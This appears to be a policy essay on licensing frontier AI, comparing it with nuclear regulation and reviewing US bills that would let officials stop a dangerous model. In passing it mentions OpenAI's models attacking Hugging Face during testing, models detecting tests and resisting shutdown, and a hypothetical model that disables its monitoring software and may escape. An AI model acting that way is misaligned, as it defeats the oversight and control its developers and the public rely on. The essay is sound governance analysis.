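A law that let only the US attorney general enforce limits on frontier AI could fail in the same way, however large its fines. The parallel is imperfect because TikTok had a foreign owner, which gave Trump a foreign-affairs argument that would be weaker for an American laboratory. Banning TikTok would also have taken the app away from 170 million users, whereas halting the training of a new model would take nothing away from existing customers, so a president might feel less pressure to leave the law unenforced. But a delay in enforcement could do more damage, because nobody could recall a dangerous model once its weights were public, whereas app stores could still have removed TikTok after a year.

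## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the independence of regulators

Under the TikTok law, the app stayed online because officials did nothing, whereas a licensing law lets nobody start until an official approves. Supporters of government licensing for frontier AI, which several bills in Congress would require, often cite nuclear power as the model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American reactors for 50 years. For most of that time presidents could not dismiss its members over policy, but it has lost much of that protection since 2025.

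### Permission before operation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made it illegal to own or run a reactor without a licence. A company has traditionally needed a construction permit before building the reactor and an operating licence before loading the fuel, though it can now apply for both at once. It has to convince the regulator that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The regulator does not have to prove that the plant is dangerous, whereas an attorney general would have to in a lawsuit. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a company to get this kind of permission before it releases a model.

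The NRC can also inspect a plant after licensing it, fine the owner and order a shutdown. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room.

At first, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some government scientists doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the Commission of suppressing such doubts to protect the industry. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

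Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. A president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

### The industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did little harm to anyone's health, but utilities realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so a company with a poor grade faces pressure from its peers.

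The utilities jointly own a company that insures their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the liability for a severe accident at any one plant. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others' plants inspected.

INPO can't close a plant, however. It had warned Peach Bottom's owner about poor management for years, with little effect. After the NRC ordered the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the owner's top executives soon left. The owner found INPO's criticism much harder to ignore once it needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

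Japan relied more heavily on self-inspection before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, blames years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors still find significant problems that American plants have missed.

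### The orders of 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House budget office for review. Earlier presidents had generally left these agencies out of that process. On 23 May he signed an order about the NRC itself, the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It accuses the Commission of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without counting the cost of having less nuclear power. The order told the NRC to:

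- decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing one's life within a year
- cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so that a slow review costs the agency money
- rewrite its regulations within 18 months, working with the White House budget office
- reorganise and cut staff, though it could add people to license new reactors
- reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

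The White House said the May orders would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. By mid-July the Commission had three members and no chair, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025). It needs at least three members to vote. By early 2026 it had five members again and a new chairman, Ho Nieh.

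The NRC's staff shrank from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). The NRC dismissed only four people. Nine in ten departing employees retired or resigned, and a federal hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing many of them. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

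Most of the people the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety, and licensing has become faster. Freedom Bunker, which favours the changes, reports that the NRC approved construction of a new type of small reactor, the BWRX-300, in 14 months, though it had once expected such a review to take 36. Crowell doubts that this pace will last. He says the agency has been reviewing applications more or less one at a time, and that reviewing several different designs at once will be harder (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*).

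Cutting inspections is more worrying than speeding up licensing, because any resulting problems can go unnoticed for years. Nilsen describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, and hours spent on emergency preparedness inspections by 56 percent. NRC officials replied that these inspections rarely find much, since plants now manage these areas well. That may be true, but plants may also manage them well because they expect to be inspected.

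### What the law protected and what it didn't

Some of the NRC's new rules weaken the separation Congress made in 1974. In October 2026 the agency began letting applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments, both of which want more reactors. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. But Nieh told senators that if an Energy Department project had tested a fuel, the NRC was "not going to recreate that". He has also defined success for the agency as "shovels in the ground", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

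Congress shares responsibility for this change. In 2024, with support from both parties, it passed the ADVANCE Act, which requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, is a clearer example of how much the legal basis matters. Congress wrote the panel into the Atomic Energy Act in 1957, so Trump could not abolish it. His order instead required the NRC to reduce it to the statutory minimum. In November the NRC published a rule that removes duties its own regulations had added, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals or examine the agency's safety research every three years. It would also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90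 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. A bill that has passed the House would write the narrower role into law.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but not when they may dismiss them. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because he wanted someone who supported his policies. Humphrey died during the lawsuit that followed.

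In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for the estate of a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. It reasoned that Congress could protect the commission's members from dismissal because their work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that it resembled the work of legislatures and courts. The ruling became the legal foundation for dozens of agencies, including the NRC.

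Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive work.

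The NRC was not a party to the case, but it also writes binding rules and enforces them against companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists it among the agencies likely to lose their independence. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated by the President Without Cause* (2026) adds that a president can now enforce White House review of agency rules by firing a commissioner who refuses to cooperate.

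The Federal Reserve kept its for-cause removal protection in a separate case the same day because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. If it could refuse a company a licence, the president could almost certainly remove its leaders at will.

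The Court left more room for bodies that only investigate and inform. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and contrasted gathering information with the power to sue. So Congress could probably set up an office whose leaders the president can't fire, to test frontier models and report to legislators. The office could publish a warning about a model but would have to leave enforcement to others.

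Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Legislators designing an AI regulator now know that presidents would control it.

### What can still insulate a regulator

Staggered terms and party balance protect regulators' independence much less than they once did. Sotomayor points out that a president can cut a term short or fire every commissioner from the other party. Both rules still have some value because the Senate must confirm replacements, which takes time.

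The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency acts. Such rules would be especially useful in a licensing system. Suppose an AI agency has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to license a model. If the president fires the two opposition members, the remaining three can't approve anything, so the firings wouldn't help a president who wants a favoured company's model released. Under a law that relies on enforcement, like the TikTok law, the same dismissals would leave the company free to carry on. But a president could also stop all new licences by emptying the agency.

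Statutory deadlines also need a default for when the agency misses them. A law could require a decision on each model within 90 days, so that officials can't delay a company indefinitely for political reasons. If the agency misses the deadline, the model should stay unlicensed and the company should be able to ask a court to order a decision. Companies would probably lobby for automatic approval instead, but then cutting the agency's staff would be a way to get models released without a review.

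Money is another way to control an agency. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress must still approve its budget every year. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting that budget by 8.1 percent, eliminating 196 jobs, and cutting the NRC inspector general's funds by 24.2 percent.

Congress could instead let an AI regulator keep and spend developers' fees without a yearly vote, as some bank regulators do. This protects an agency from Congress better than from a president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to ask for the next instalment. Fixed, automatic payments would be safer, though the agency's head could still leave the money unspent.

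A duty to publish reasons makes political interference easier to see and challenge. The law could require the agency's technical staff to publish their findings on a model before its appointed leaders vote. Leaders who licensed the model against the staff's advice would have to explain why, and a judge could overturn the decision if the explanation ignored the evidence. Firing a commissioner doesn't change the standard a court applies to the agency's reasoning.

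Courts can help only if someone is able to bring a case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by Texas and a landowner to an NRC licence for storing nuclear waste, because neither had been a party to the agency's own proceeding. The NRC has since set time limits of six to 18 months for hearings on contested licences, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A law on AI should state who may take part in a licensing decision and then appeal it, because otherwise the only party may be the company that wants the licence.

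The president can't dismiss a state attorney general, so enforcement shared with the states survives *Slaughter*. Nuclear law is a poor model for this, because it reserves regulation of reactors' radiation safety for the federal government. An AI statute could let states sue to stop any company that releases a model without a licence. The case would be simple to prove, since a judge would only have to check whether the licence existed. States couldn't do much if a federal agency that deferred to the president granted a licence it should have refused, unless the statute also let them appeal the decision.

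### The case for presidential control

Roberts mainly argues that voters need to know whom to blame. If five commissioners with protected jobs block a useful technology or approve a dangerous one, the public can't vote them out, and the president can truthfully say that the commissioners made the decision. Roberts also doubts that independence removes politics, since an agency that doesn't answer to the president may listen more to Congress.

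This argument is serious when applied to a regulator with power over an industry as important as AI. A decision to stop a model could affect the economy and national defence, and leaving that decision to unelected officials is uncomfortable. Sotomayor answers that presidents already had considerable influence, because they choose the chair and shape the budget.

Elections are also a slow and imprecise check on a safety regulator. Voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and the harm from a weak inspection programme may appear only after the president who benefited politically from a fast launch has left office. If a limit is meant to hold under pressure, these are good reasons to give the regulator some protection from the president while keeping it accountable to the president.

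### What licensing has cost

According to Trump's order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American nuclear operator, complained that regulators make companies answer "silly questions", NBC Los Angeles reports.

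Delaying a reactor can also cause deaths. A 300-megawatt reactor like the BWRX-300, running 90 percent of the time, would produce about 4.3 terawatt-hours in the 22 months that the faster review saved. Our World in Data estimates that coal power causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and gas about three. Nuclear power causes far fewer than either, even counting the worst accidents. Starting the reactor 22 months earlier would therefore prevent about 100 deaths if it replaced coal, and about a dozen if it replaced gas.

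The order's figures overstate the NRC's share of the blame, however. The agency also authorised reactors that companies never finished, and cheap natural gas made many projects unattractive. For the two reactors that opened, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, licensing took nearly four years and construction took another 11 and 12 years, so instant approval would have cut the total time by only about a quarter.

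Licensing could take up a larger share of a frontier model's useful life than of a reactor's. An 18-month review is short for a reactor that may run for 60 years or more, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year, before the same review ended. An AI regulator would need to finish reviews in weeks and have enough experts to examine several models at once. Those experts would probably be hard to keep. Nuclear start-ups have recently been hiring away NRC staff for far more than the government pays, and AI companies could presumably offer even more.

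### Where reactors and AI models differ

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, and combine those rates into a probability of core damage. The NRC has long used a benchmark of about one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so a licensing official would have to rely on tests that might miss a dangerous ability or that the model might detect as tests. The meaning of "adequate protection" would therefore be up to the officials in charge, and a president who can replace them would have more influence over it than over a technical standard.

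A reactor also stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it, but revoking a model's licence would not remove copies that had already spread.

AI can also become dangerous before its public release. A new reactor poses little radiation risk until someone loads the fuel and starts it, so an operating licence comes in time. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and a licence required only for public release would not have prevented that. The nuclear construction permit is a better precedent, because an AI equivalent could require approval before a large training run and again before the developer lets the model act autonomously inside the company.

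INPO would be difficult to copy too. Many utilities have sold power in separate territories, and regulators have let them recover their costs from customers, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers and guard their methods. They might accept a common inspector if insurers or a licensing agency required it, but the utilities accepted one only after a meltdown and under pressure from both.

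## Federal bills that would let the government stop a frontier model

A company can release a frontier model without federal approval, though it would need a federal licence to operate a nuclear plant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is the main federal body that tests frontier models, but it can test only what companies let it test. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then under another name, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI also works with Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. If CAISI's testers find a model dangerous, they can warn the company and other officials, but they can't delay the release.

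President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary, so a company that released its model before the 30 days were up would not break the law.

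### How the government stopped two models anyway

Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. It told the company in a letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person lives in the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

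The stop lasted from 12 June until the department lifted it on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A bipartisan group of House members wrote to ask why the government had acted and whether other companies should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that officials had given no public explanation.

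The federal government can already stop a model, but only by interpreting an export law broadly. That law sets no safety standard for models and doesn't limit how long a stop can last. Congress also exempted most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic would probably have had a harder time in court than it did against the Pentagon. LawAI argued that the incident showed the need for a lawful and transparent process.

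### Who could stop a model under each proposal

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two more proposals: a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and a shutdown bill from Representative Ted Lieu.

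| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The same amount of harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | The model meets the bill's definition of superintelligence |
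| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents |

The FRONTIER Act would cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Most of its reporting duties would apply to "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over the previous 36 months. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator.

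Large developers would write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. Each developer would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

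At least every six months, the evaluator would report whether the company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the risk. Under that standard, a very useful model could be allowed a larger risk than a less useful one, even though the people harmed in a disaster may not be the ones who benefit. The bill doesn't list refusing the evaluator's recommended fixes as a punishable violation. A company must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the evaluator must give an opinion on whether that is enough. If it isn't, the main way to force a change is the Commerce Secretary's emergency order.

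Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan published a summary of the redraft with floor preemption on 19 November. The redraft would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither account mentions a change to the emergency order.

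The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. That would block much of California's plan for state-licensed auditors, though perhaps not its proposed power to shut down a model, which falls outside those areas. The redraft's change to preemption would probably let California have both the auditors and the shutdown power.

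Anthropic's draft has weaker rules for evaluators. They would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on the companies' own security, and Bullock thought it gave evaluators better access to information than the FRONTIER Act.

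The Sanders-Casar bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover some existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a model had to meet them all, a company could argue that its model fell just short of one.

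A pause that lasts until an agency exists also has a useful default, since it would continue if Congress or the president delayed setting up the agency. But someone would still have to enforce the pause against a company that ignored it, and a president can decline to do so, as happened with the TikTok law.

Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Any other power to stop a model depends on that ability, because a company can't carry out a shutdown order without it. But the Homeland Security Secretary could use the bill's shutdown power only after a system had caused a catastrophic incident, which is too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

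Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Lau and colleagues report that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill in November.

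### An evaluator's warning, hour by hour

Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model to run its own research. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its outside evaluator concludes that the model has learned to switch off the software that monitors it. The evaluator thinks the model could escape at any moment and cause more than $1 billion in damage to outside computer systems. The company disagrees and keeps the model running.

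Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and no later than 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company may keep using the model in the meantime. If the evaluator calls at 10 a.m. on Monday, the Secretary could consult the under secretary and deliver a provisional order that afternoon. At this stage the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the danger is imminent, not a technical assessment. Normally the company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time for it.

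The order takes effect when the company receives it. It also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs. Disobeying the order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. Congress must receive a copy within three days.

The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the stop, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

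The company would have to wait for a final order before asking the federal district court in Washington to review the stop. The judge could lift the stop if the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, a standard that gives officials considerable discretion. The stop would continue during the case unless the judge suspended it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce, which would then have to petition a judge of the same court. The court could halt a public release or a model used only inside a company. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, reads the draft as requiring Commerce to show why no alternative to a stop would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, Hashim reports, and would have to consider the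 harm that stopping the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

If the evaluator called on Monday morning, Commerce's lawyers took two days, and the judge took one, the model would run until Thursday. If the evaluator used its full 72 hours, the model would run until Sunday.

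Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the thresholds are so high that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not meet any of them. That is probably too strong, at least for the power to stop a model, because the test is about future risk and a judge could infer a large risk from a small attack. But Commerce would have to prove that the next attack could be far worse than the last, which is hard to do in two days.

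### If the Commerce Secretary does nothing

The FRONTIER Act requires the evaluator to warn the Secretary but doesn't require the Secretary to act. The warning would also go to state attorneys general who had signed up for the evaluators' reports and referrals. They could sue a company that withheld information from its evaluator, but they couldn't issue or enforce an emergency order. But the bill leaves general state laws in place, so an attorney general could still sue the company for endangering the public, as California's did after the Hugging Face attack.

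If Commerce refused to act, Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model by other means. No other federal agency could act, and Hashim reports that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for something very similar to a suspension, a court order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

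Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft by comparing its court process with the one for urgent workplace dangers. Under the workplace safety law of 1970, the Labor Department must ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger. If the labor secretary arbitrarily fails to do so, the endangered employees can ask a judge to order the secretary to act. The FRONTIER Act has no clause like this, and no published account of Anthropic's draft mentions one.

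Congress could adapt the idea by letting the evaluator or a state attorney general go to the judge if the Secretary had not acted within 72 hours of a warning. A judge might question whether either had standing to sue. A state could cite the danger to its own residents and property, which would probably be a stronger basis for standing than an evaluator's professional disagreement.

### If the Secretary acts for political reasons

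The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final order exists. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it to a judge, even if there were no real danger and the president was just angry with the company. The June stop of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so it would have fit within that period.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company that said the Secretary was punishing it for its opinions would be challenging how the Secretary used the power, so its claim might not fit the exception. Anthropic won on such a claim in California. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims from court, but a company could lose weeks of business while they decided.

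The bill stops the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. It also makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could try to avoid that clause by using export controls again and citing national security in general. The company could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was the real reason, but it would have little evidence if officials gave no explanation.

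Anthropic's draft protects companies better, because the government would have to convince a judge first. Bullock thought this made some sense for anyone who distrusts the executive branch, since a president who disliked a company could easily abuse an emergency power. But Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, so it might not have prevented what happened to Anthropic in June.

Officials could also abuse either power just by threatening to use it. A Secretary could privately threaten to stop a company's model unless the company changed its position on something else, and no court would hear about it. The threat would be weaker under Anthropic's draft, because the company would know that Commerce had to prove its case.

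### A fast order or a judge first

Mowshowitz argues that the government should take a dangerous model down first and hear disputes afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. The mine safety law supports this approach better than the workplace law Cimino cited. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the miners out immediately, without going to a judge, because a roof can fall before a judge rules. A model about to copy itself to outside computers could also do so within minutes.

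The value of stopping a model before a judge rules depends on the chance of disaster during the wait. Suppose that stopping an internal model costs its developer $10 million a day and that a judge needs three days to rule. Stopping it immediately then costs $30 million more than waiting. That is worth paying if the chance of disaster in those three days is above 3 percent for a disaster that would cost $1 billion, or above 0.06 percent for one that would cost $50 billion.

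This calculation leaves out the risks of abuse and honest mistakes. Evaluators may misread a test, and the Secretary may lack the staff to notice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for saying so little about the office that would carry it out. A judge would make both sides produce their evidence, and a company is more likely to share bad news with an evaluator if one phone call can't shut it down. Cimino accepted that the standard of proof can't be so high that the government never uses the power to halt a model, but said that the power "should be guarded against abuse".

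The Commerce Secretary is also a poor choice for a neutral official. Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, has discussed how the government should hold shares in AI companies. But after the Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies, a president could probably dismiss any other official Congress gave this power to.

The argument for speed is stronger for the first few days, but it doesn't justify keeping a judge out for up to 45 days. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require Commerce to defend the order in court within, for example, five days. The order would lapse unless the judge extended it. California's expert panel proposed something similar for the state. A judge might struggle with the technical evidence in five days, but could keep the stop in place for another week or two while both sides prepared.

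### When a company drafts the law

In June 2026, before its draft leaked, Anthropic published a framework that asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). The framework listed four catastrophic risks, and the draft's stop power covers all of them except AI-accelerated AI research. Anthropic also wrote at the time that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

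Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained that the draft was weaker than the June framework and, in places, than existing state law. It would still override state law. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic feared the government's power over it more than a government too weak to control the industry. Anthropic's fear of government power was understandable after June, but a law written around its experience would also protect its less careful rivals.

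Cimino replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said its preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the language (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic was working on policies to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator and to let the government slow the whole industry.

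Legislators need the companies' knowledge, because few outsiders know how a company uses its unreleased models or how quickly it can shut one down. Bullock also gave Anthropic some credit for proposing more than other frontier companies had. The secrecy is harder to defend, because experts found the draft's main weaknesses within days of seeing it, and they saw it only because someone leaked it. If Anthropic had published the draft when giving it to Congress, lawmakers could have read the criticism alongside the text. The EU consulted the companies on its code of practice without letting any of them choose the starting point.

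A company can also influence a bill by objecting to it. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The dispute was reportedly over whether the Commerce Department should have continuing power to seek injunctions.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's redraft by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him.

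Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", according to CNA. He might accept a law that gives his Commerce Secretary more power over AI companies, but would have less reason to accept one that required the Secretary to go to a judge or limited the use of export controls.

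Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the June draft that the FRONTIER Act came from "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

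Support for a law has grown since the summer. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, will enter the House in January. Audits and incident reporting have the best chance of passing, since large developers and safety advocates both support versions of them. The emergency power will probably be the hardest part to agree on, because Democrats who want a quick way to stop a model would be giving that power to Trump's Commerce Secretary for the next two years.
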